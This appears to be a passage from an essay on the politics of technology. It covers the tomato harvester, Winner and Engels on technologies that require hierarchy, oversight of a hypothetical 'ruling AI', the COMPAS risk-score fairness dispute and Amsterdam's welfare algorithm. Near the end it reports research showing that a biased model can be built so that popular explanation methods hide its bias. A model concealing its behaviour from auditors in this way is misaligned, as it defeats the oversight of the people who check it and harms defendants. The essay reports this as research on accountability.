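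Runsten and LeVeen would find this account too innocent, because they see the harvester as a weapon in a conflict between growers and workers. It let growers replace male pickers with sorters, about 80 percent of them women, who earned roughly 20 percent less and worked at the speed of the belt. Strikes in 1974 raised wages by 50 cents an hour, and a state law in 1975 gave farm workers the right to organise. Growers then adopted electronic sorters, which by one estimate eliminated another 12,000 to 14,000 jobs.

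Both accounts can be right, because they concern different groups harmed by the harvester. There is no evidence that anyone set out to ruin small growers, but the whole purpose of the machine was to reduce the need for pickers, and many of the growers who bought it wanted protection against strikes and rising wages. Still, the harvester would have been worth buying even for a grower who had nothing against unions. This distinguishes it from the moulding machines in Winner's example, which Cyrus McCormick II installed at his Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s to get rid of union men. Those machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years, once the union was gone.

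The harvester also gave its designers, Hanna and Lorenzen, very little power. It was the canners and the largest growers who ended up in charge of people's wages. So the people who gain power from an artifact may not be its designers.

### The lawsuit over the university's research

In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project and a number of farm workers sued the university. They argued that it was spending public money on research that helped a few private interests at the expense of small farmers, workers and consumers. The university replied that accepting this argument "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application".

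The harvester was the plaintiffs' leading example. They said it had put 18,000 people out of work and 3,500 growers out of business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*. The first figure may be a mistake, since 18,000 is also the number of workers who still had jobs in 1972. Over eight years the plaintiffs dropped, or judges dismissed, every claim but one. The abandoned claims included an allegation that some of the university's regents had improper interests in companies that benefited from the research.

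The surviving claim concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which funds agricultural research in the states. In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ruled that the act and later federal laws required the university to give "primary consideration" to small family farmers. He gave the university 90 days to plan a revision of its $116-million-a-year research programme. Only about $4 million of its research money came from the federal government, but that money supported 528 of its 1,327 projects.

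The university appealed and won. Presiding Justice Low (1989), in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, wrote that the term "small family farmer" does not appear in the act or its legislative history, and that courts are not the place to debate national farm policy. Low also noted that the trial court had never found that Hatch Act money paid for research that harmed small farmers or anyone else. The university acknowledged that it had no process for assessing how its research affected particular groups, but the appeal court held that it did not need one.

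The plaintiffs had some success outside court. Carlisle-Cummins credits the bad publicity with forcing the university to create a Small Farm Center in 1979, and the Project later helped write a bill that funded research on sustainable farming. But neither gave anyone a way to contest the harvester itself. By the time of the final ruling, machines had been harvesting nearly the whole crop for almost twenty years.

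### Engels and the atomic bomb

A different design might have changed who gained from the harvester. A smaller and cheaper machine could have suited a 20-acre farm. Even the large machine did not have to belong to a large farm, since some canners bought machines and leased them to their growers. But Winner thought some technologies come with a particular order of authority whatever their design.

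Friedrich Engels made an argument of this kind in *On Authority* (1872) against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority, by which he meant the imposition of one person's will on another. He asks the reader to suppose that the revolution has already happened and the workers own everything. In a spinning mill, cotton still has to go through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and steam still drives the machines. The workers can agree among themselves when to start, but then they must all start at that time. Engels suggests writing over the factory gate, after Dante, "Leave, ye that enter in, all autonomy behind!" A railway needs the same discipline to prevent accidents, and on a ship in danger everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person.

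Engels's examples prove less than he seems to think. They show that individuals have to go along with a decision once somebody has made it, but not that the same few people must always make it. In the mill, he lets the workers settle questions through a delegate or, where possible, by majority vote, and he allows a committee to run the railway. Only the ship example supports the stronger claim, and only "in time of danger". The anarchists answered that workers would merely be entrusting their delegates with a commission, and Engels ridiculed this as changing the names of things. But it matters a good deal to people taking orders whether they can replace whoever gives them.

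Winner's atomic bomb is a stronger example. The bomb is so lethal that it needs a strict chain of command, closed to anything that might make its workings unpredictable. This is true in democracies as well as dictatorships. A democracy might require several officials to agree before a launch, but it could not let a public meeting control the bomb.

The bomb *requires* its hierarchy, in the sense that nobody could practically keep a bomb without it. Winner contrasts this with technologies that are only *strongly compatible* with a particular political order. Advocates of solar power say it suits local, democratic control because people can put panels almost anywhere and understand how to run them. They do not say it requires democracy, and one company could presumably own all the panels.

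It is often hard to tell whether a technology requires a particular political arrangement or is only strongly compatible with it. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways needed a hierarchy of professional managers, since small family firms could not run them safely. Others pointed to worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that large industries could do without such a hierarchy. Winner does not settle the matter and doubts that evidence alone could, because the answer depends partly on how much efficiency people would give up for a say in their work. He observes that people often dismiss appeals to liberty or equality as "no way to run a railroad".

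Winner also separates conditions inside a technical system from those outside it. Engels was writing about life inside the mill, while the solar advocates were mainly interested in the society around the panels. Conditions inside a system can affect those outside, as in a study Winner cites by Russell Ayres of plans to use plutonium as reactor fuel. Guarding the plutonium would begin inside the system with security checks on workers, but Ayres thought that if anyone stole some, the case for "turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming. Ordinary citizens might then face wiretaps and searches.

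### Who would have to run a ruling AI

The political philosopher Mathias Risse applies Winner's distinction to AI and classes it with the flexible technologies. For Risse, AI is political in the way that roads are. A road network can serve everyone or leave some people unable to reach a decent job, and AI can likewise strengthen democracy or autocracy, depending on how people use it. But Risse is mostly thinking of AI that helps citizens and officials, for instance by running public online forums or analysing what people need. Risse is much warier of handing government over to an AI system, partly because building one would give the state unprecedented capacities that somebody could hijack. An AI that governs may therefore be more like the atomic bomb, even if AI in general is flexible.

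There is a serious case that a ruling AI would require centralised control. It would need data centres, large amounts of electricity, and people able to train and repair it, and only a few organisations can train the most advanced systems. Anyone who could secretly alter it could change the law for the whole country, so its keepers would have to restrict access severely. If it stopped paying pensions one night, somebody would have to fix it before an assembly could meet. Engels made a similar argument about a ship in danger, where everyone must immediately obey one person.

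Who is in charge inside a ruling AI system would also matter more than who is in charge inside a mill. A mill owner commands the mill's workers, but people outside the mill can have a different government. Whoever controls the AI's data centre can change the rules for everyone outside it.

Still, all this shows only that the machine needs skilled staff and tight security. Parliaments employ lawyers to draft statutes without letting them decide what the law should be. Similarly, an assembly could vote on changes to the AI, one team of engineers could make them, and a rival team could test whether the new version did what the assembly had asked. The system could reject any update that several independent bodies had not signed. Unlike plutonium, a trained model could also be made safer by distributing it. The model is a file, so institutions that distrust one another could each run a copy and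 compare the results, and someone who tampered with one copy would have to tamper with the rest to avoid detection.

The people who approve the changes need not be a permanent class, either. Risse describes how each of ancient Athens' ten tribes sent fifty men to the Council of 500 for a year, chosen by lot using a slotted stone device. The constant turnover left no one well placed to seize power. Women and enslaved people were excluded, but a modern country could draw lots among all its citizens.

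The comparison with the bomb is weakest on timing. A single unauthorised launch is a catastrophe, and an authorised one may have to happen within minutes. A change in how a machine assesses pension claims can usually wait for a public debate, as an amendment to a statute does. In an emergency, the engineers could be allowed to restore the last approved version but not to write a new one. Winner remarks that a ship at sea may need a captain, but one tied up at the dock "needs only a caretaker". Much of the upkeep of a ruling AI could likewise be a caretaker's work.

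The weaker reading therefore seems right. A ruling AI would require maintainers, but they would not have to be a small, closed group with the final say. Having a ruling AI would still make such a group likely, because rival teams and duplicate data centres cost money and slow everything down, and someone would soon call them impractical. The assembly might also approve changes it did not understand. Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology whom Risse discusses, described technicians who present politicians with the possible solutions and their probable consequences, then withdraw. Whoever draws up that list already has much of the power, even if others vote on it. Winner adds that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit make the choice hard to change. The safeguards would therefore probably have to be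 in place before the AI began to rule.

Karl Marx, unlike Engels, thought that advanced machinery would eventually make the old hierarchy of the workshop obsolete. A ruling AI that repaired and retrained itself might offer a similar way around the problem, but only if nobody could alter or stop it. Anyone who could would be its maintainer, however rarely they had to do anything. If nobody could, the people it ruled would have no one to go to when a rule turned out to be bad.

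## A risk score for criminal defendants

In parts of the United States, a judge deciding whether to send someone to prison may see a score from a program whose formula is secret. The best known of these programs is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed it in 1998 and still owns it. COMPAS scores people individually, unlike a low bridge, which stops every tall vehicle, so researchers can count its mistakes and see whom they harm.

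### How COMPAS turns answers into a score

The scores come from 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and officials answer the rest from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Northpointe told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, that its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but it withheld the calculations as proprietary.

Each COMPAS scale uses only some of the answers. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, lists five inputs to the scale for violent reoffending: history of violence, history of breaking the terms of supervision, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. Northpointe has published which variables go into each scale but keeps their weights secret.

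COMPAS ranks the formula's raw number against those of a comparison group of offenders, called a norm group, and then gives the defendant a score from 1 to 10. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a 4 means about 60 percent of the norm group looks riskier than the defendant and 30 percent looks less risky. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

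A COMPAS score depends on the norm group, the people a defendant is compared with, and the agency using COMPAS chooses that group. A probation office can compare a woman with other women on probation, or with a mixture of women in prison, in jail and on probation. The choice could move her from medium to high even if her answers stayed the same. Wisconsin's corrections department once drafted a report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, on which group to use for its offenders.

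### The Loomis case

The leading case on such scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS charts that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also warned that courts should not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in setting the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

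Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe would not disclose how it had weighed his answers. The court rejected this argument because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his twelve arrests. He could correct any wrong answers and argue from other evidence that the score was too high.

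This allowed Loomis to contest the facts in his file but not the rule that turned them into a score. A defendant who thinks that twelve arrests should count for less cannot find out how much they counted. Even the lawyers could not agree on how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She added that "the court needed all the help it could get" but had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

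Loomis also objected that COMPAS judged him by what similar people had done. The court conceded that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a record of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court thought judges could address this by treating the score as one factor among many.

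The court therefore limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Sentencing reports must warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about racial bias. But judges may still consider the score when they decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. If they decide that the offender cannot, the usual alternative is prison, so the score can still influence whether someone is imprisoned.

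The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge said he would have given exactly the same one without the score. If he was right, COMPAS did not change Loomis's sentence, but someone who has seen a score cannot easily tell what he would have thought without it. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the ruling as permission for the state to keep using COMPAS to aid judges.

### ProPublica's study of Broward County

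Seven weeks before the ruling, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The article opens with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old arrested in Florida after she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. COMPAS rated her high risk, but two years later she had no new charges.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the study behind the article. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions. They matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested that person for a new offence within two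 years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. The main comparison covered 7,214 people. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as flagged, because Northpointe had written in its guide that both attracted more interest from supervision agencies than low scores did.

Four measures are needed to follow the dispute. The *base rate* is the share of a group who reoffend. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. ProPublica's counts give these figures:

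| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged. White reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have received a low score. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about three times the rate for white defendants.

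*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica's two-year sample contained too many reoffenders, so its overall base rate was 45.1 percent when it should have been 36.2 percent. The mistake also distorted the predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were ProPublica's main evidence.

### Why both sides were right

Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair by a different measure, since similar proportions of each race reoffended among the people it labelled high risk. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the Broward data score by score and found that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both races. It is reasonable to want this, because if a 7 meant a greater risk for white defendants than for Black ones, a judge who wanted accurate predictions would have a reason to take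 race into account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right, which is now the usual view.

An example shows how that is possible. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In the first group 500 will reoffend, and in the second 300 will. In each group, a tool flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend. By these two measures, it seems to treat the groups identically.

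In the first group, the tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total. The other 200 are among the group's 500 non-reoffenders, which gives a false positive rate of 40 percent. In the second group, the tool flags 300 people, including 180 of the 300 reoffenders. The other 120 are among the group's 700 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 17.1 percent. A person who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

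Chouldechova gives the general formula. If p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The last term is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and multiplying it by p gives the flagged reoffenders as a share of the whole group. The middle fraction is the number of false alarms for each correct flag, so multiplying by it gives the false alarms as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the non-reoffenders, which is the false positive rate. This rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40 for the first group and 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.171 for the second. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates have to differ.

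Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17.1 percent would make the groups unequal in some other way. If 60 percent of flagged people must still be reoffenders, the tool can flag only about 129 of the first group's 500 reoffenders, missing 74 percent of them, compared with 40 percent in the second group. If the tool must still catch 60 percent of reoffenders in both groups, 78 percent of the people it flags in the first group would have to be reoffenders, compared with 60 percent in the second. A flag would then mean something different in each group, and the tool would have to become much more accurate for the first.

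Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar theorem about scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who get a score of, say, 70 percent, 70 percent reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
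- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect, meaning the available information shows exactly who will reoffend, or if the base rates are equal. With equal base rates, even giving everybody the same score would meet the conditions, though it would be useless. Similarly, a method can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

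Neither exception applied in Broward County, so some inequality was unavoidable, but the base rates explain only part of it. If the races had differed only in their base rates, Chouldechova's formula would have given Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.9, mostly because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of Black reoffenders and only 52 percent of white ones. This difference comes from applying one cut-off to two groups whose scores are spread differently, and a separate cut-off for each race would have changed it.

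### Who made the choice

Somebody has to decide which kind of equality to give up, because the choice cannot be made by mathematics alone. For COMPAS, Northpointe largely made that decision. In its 2012 guide, the company responded to an earlier study that had concluded the tool's accuracy varied by ethnicity. Northpointe fairly objected that the study included only one white reoffender, and cited its own research in Michigan, which had found no significant ethnic differences in how well the scores predicted. The company was therefore already defending COMPAS by how well it predicted for each group four years before the ProPublica dispute.

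Northpointe defended COMPAS on race by arguing that the same score meant the same risk for defendants of different races. The scores did not meet this standard for men and women, which suggests that it was optional. By default, COMPAS ranks women against women and men against men. Women reoffend less often, so a woman may be less of a risk than a man with the same score. In Broward County, 47.5 percent of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. ProPublica also found that women were 19 percent more likely than otherwise similar men to get a medium or high score.

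How much the choice matters depends on what officials do with a flag. Chouldechova considers a court that adds a fixed penalty for everyone the tool flags. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the races equals the added penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added six months in jail, Black non-reoffenders would serve about 1.3 more months on average than white ones, based on the Broward figures. If a flag led to a place in a helpful treatment programme, the same error rates would favour Black defendants.

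Northpointe and ProPublica both counted new arrests as reoffending, a choice they might have questioned. In the example of the two groups, suppose that 500 people in each group commit a new crime, but the police catch all 500 in the first group and only 300 in the second. The recorded base rates would be 50 and 30 percent, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes a related point about the inputs, that racial profiling influences how many prior arrests a person has. Nobody knows how much of the gap in Broward arose in this way. If much of it did, Northpointe's defence is weaker, because a score can match the arrest rates of both races perfectly and still be wrong about how often they reoffend.

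Public officials also made some of the decisions. The agencies chose the norm groups, the county decided to use the scores before trial, and Wisconsin's judges decided how far to trust them. The law may also have limited Northpointe's options. *A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022) describes a company that wants to stop its job advertisements from steering women towards lower-paid work. The most effective method is to give the model each user's gender, but its lawyers explain that US anti-discrimination law forbids this. Separate cut-offs for Black and white defendants would probably face the same objection.

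It is also unclear whether anyone at Northpointe saw this as a choice in 1998. Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues, did not publish their proofs until 2016, and a company that wants accurate predictions will tend towards Northpointe's kind of fairness without thinking about it. Since 2016, however, the company has known that its preferred standard disadvantages some defendants, who have had no say at any stage. Designers can make such choices in public, as the city of Amsterdam later did when it tried to build a fair welfare algorithm.

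### Could a careful designer have made COMPAS neutral?

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, distinguishes three sources of bias, and COMPAS has been exposed to all of them. *Preexisting bias* comes from society and would exist without the computer, as when arrest records reflect where the police patrol. *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the technology or from the need to turn human matters into numbers. COMPAS rates a score of 4 as low risk and a score of 5 as medium risk, however little the two defendants differ. *Emergent bias* appears when people use a system in circumstances its designers did not plan for. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision, and the Wisconsin court told judges to bear in mind that it was not designed for sentencing.

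The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023) that a neutral tool is impossible, so a designer who removed all three would still not have one. A learning algorithm generalises from past cases to new ones, and many different rules will fit the same past cases. Its designers need another reason to prefer one rule, such as that it is simpler or agrees better with existing beliefs. Johnson draws on feminist philosophers of science, who argue that such preferences are not politically neutral. A preference for agreement with existing beliefs, for example, tends to preserve existing prejudices. Designers also have to decide how strong the evidence must be before the program draws a conclusion, which depends on how bad a mistake would be.

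This last point applies to the COMPAS score as well as the flag. If COMPAS simply reported a probability, such as a 40 percent chance of rearrest, the court could supply the values needed to decide whether to jail the defendant. But COMPAS reports a rank within a norm group that somebody selected, labels it low, medium or high, and predicts arrests because those are what the records contain. A preference for simple formulas seems less troubling. A simple formula may hurt some defendants more than a complicated one would, but it is also easier to check.

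### Whether judges do any better

A judge without COMPAS still has to guess who will reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to people as much as to software, so a judge cannot avoid the trade-off by ignoring the score. Judges have false positive rates too, although hardly anyone calculates them. Simons and Frankel write that in human decisions, conflicts between ideas of equality could stay "buried within the opacity of the human mind".

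There is good evidence that statistical tools predict better than professional judgement. Chouldechova, who does not defend COMPAS, notes a large literature in which they tend to be more accurate. Severson cites more recent work, including a 2025 study by Viljoen and colleagues, suggesting that they are also less biased on balance. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues examined bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 40 percent fewer people without more missed dates. They also found that stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of predicted risk, rather than starting with the riskiest, so whether a defendant went home depended partly on which judge he got. The estimates come from a simulation, and judges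 may have had aims that the algorithm ignored, such as keeping a parent at home.

People can also reproduce the racial pattern without knowing the defendants' race. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, gave online volunteers short descriptions of Broward defendants that left out race. The volunteers' pooled guesses were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. They wrongly predicted reoffending for 37 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27 percent of the white ones. The volunteers were not judges and had tidy summaries to read, but the results suggest that removing the software would leave much of the disparity in place and that COMPAS was not especially accurate.

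So human judges make the same trade-off, but less consistently. Defenders of automation use this inconsistency to argue against officials' discretion in general. Their claim that judges also make the choice less visibly is less convincing. A Wisconsin judge has to explain a sentence in open court, an appeal court can overturn the sentence if the judge didn't explain the reasoning, and voters can remove the judge at the next election. A formula could in principle be much easier to inspect than a mind, but COMPAS lacks this advantage because its developer keeps the weights secret.

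Secrecy does not seem to make the score much more accurate either. Abrahamson cites a study in which a model with just four variables (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A court could print such a formula on a single page, and defendants could argue about how much each arrest should count. The comparison with judges is therefore a good argument for using scores but does little to justify keeping them secret.

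Consistency also has a drawback when the rule is bad. One judge's odd habits affect only the people in that judge's courtroom, and other judges may have different habits. According to Severson, hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, so a questionable weight in its formula could affect defendants in all of them.

### COMPAS in 2025 and 2026

COMPAS is still used in courts and elsewhere. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses it to decide where to house people who are still there about three days after they arrive. Severson's draft evaluation, dated January 2026, covers 40,170 stays between 2021 and 2024. Staff may override the recommended security level for any of fourteen approved reasons, and they did so in about 4.8 percent of cases. Wisconsin's corrections department had expected its own staff to disagree with such tools about 10 percent of the time. The low override rate in Bernalillo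 County may mean that the recommendations were usually sensible, or that staff seldom questioned them.

Researchers have repeatedly studied the Broward data, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* calls COMPAS the most extensively studied case in algorithmic fairness. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) trains models on a newer dataset, which the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, assembled in 2021, and tests whether racial differences in the models' errors are larger than chance would produce. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes the common view that making a tool fairer must reduce public safety. If it is right, officials have less reason to accept unequal error rates. The theorems would still apply, because they concern conflicts between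 kinds of fairness and hold regardless of how much safety a society is willing to give up.

Defendants may be unable to learn what a score is based on, even if they are given an explanation of it. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020, partly with COMPAS data, that a biased model can be designed so that two popular methods of explaining predictions don't reveal its bias. A court that ordered a company to supply explanations, but not the formula, might therefore learn very little.

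In March 2026 a task force on AI published a guide for police, courts and prisons. The Council on Criminal Justice's *National Task Force Releases New Framework to Help Criminal Justice Agencies* (2026) describes it as a structured way to evaluate and oversee AI tools. Before buying a tool, a county that followed the guide might ask the seller how often it flags people who do not reoffend, and whether that rate differs by race. Defendants would still depend on the county to ask these questions and on the company to answer them.

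## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays out childcare benefits, used a risk model to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and nationality was one factor in the score. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the system penalised people for having a second nationality or a low income, as if either were a sign of deceit. The authority also kept secret blacklists, compiled partly from unsubstantiated tips, and parents on them got higher risk scores. Amnesty International (2025) considers it ethnic profiling when officials select people for checks partly because of their nationality or origin.

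Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A small paperwork mistake could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, and the debts pushed some families into poverty. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax authority, but also parliament for passing a harsh law and the courts for upholding a strict reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021. A more even-handed model would have spread the accusations differently, but the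 repayment rule would still have ruined people the model flagged by mistake.

Amsterdam's welfare department had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 the city began designing a better system, *Slimme Check* (Smart Check), and this time it aimed to make the system fair.

### What Smart Check did

The Pulitzer Center's article comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters its code and documents as soon as they asked, but European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters instead wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The reporters therefore had to trust the city's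 numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of applicants, and more than half of the investigations of applications found nothing wrong. Smart Check would take over the caseworkers' first screening. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, which lists government algorithms, one employee would then check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. Smart Check could therefore expose applicants to a stressful inquiry, though it could not refuse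 them benefits.

The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. In one document, the city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

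The team chose an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model calculates a separate contribution for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, and adds them up. Anyone with access to the model can see how much an input, such as a person's assets, raised or lowered the total. Smart Check used fifteen inputs, including assets, income, housing, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses the city had on file. The team left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. Smart Check flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56 for further investigation.

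The designers knew that leaving out nationality does not remove every variable correlated with it. O'Sullivan gives frequent changes of address as an example of a variable that seems neutral but can stand in for poverty or migration status. Smart Check's count of addresses might have done the same.

The training data were a bigger problem. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations which inputs were associated with applications worth investigating. But people had chosen those cases for investigation, so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only 7 percent of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The city and the reporters counted someone as wrongly flagged when human investigators disagreed with the model, but the investigators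 could be wrong too.

### Which mistakes to share out equally

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
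| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the second. As with COMPAS, an imperfect model cannot equalise all the measures when the groups' base rates differ. The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second, which is close to the one Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. This was a reasonable choice, and the city wrote down its reasons.

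A weakness of the city's measure is that it divides the wrong flags by everyone in a group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The figures above imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch people in the data needed investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group, it would be perfectly fair by the city's measure. But all the wrong flags would fall on people whose applications were in order, who made up 40 percent of the non-Dutch group and 53 percent of the Dutch group. Among these people, a non-Dutch applicant would have a 37 percent chance of being flagged, and a Dutch applicant 28 percent. An applicant worried about her own chances of being wrongly flagged would probably have preferred the fourth measure.

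It is also unclear how much weight a court would have given any of these measures. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists often still do not know how far such methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### The bias that changed direction

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also took the unusual step of measuring the bias of its own caseworkers, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

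To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. In the standard version of this technique, the weights make the label statistically independent of the group. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each of two groups, and 60 in the first and 40 in the second were labeled investigation-worthy. Half of all the people have that label, so each of the 60 labeled cases in the first group gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each of the other 40 gets 50/40, or 1.25. The second group gets the reverse. After weighting, half of each group seems to have needed investigation, so the model is less likely to treat inputs typical of the first group as suspicious. Amsterdam shifted the weights in this way between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. This required using nationality in training, even though it was not one of the model's inputs.

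In tests this seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

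The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction:

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

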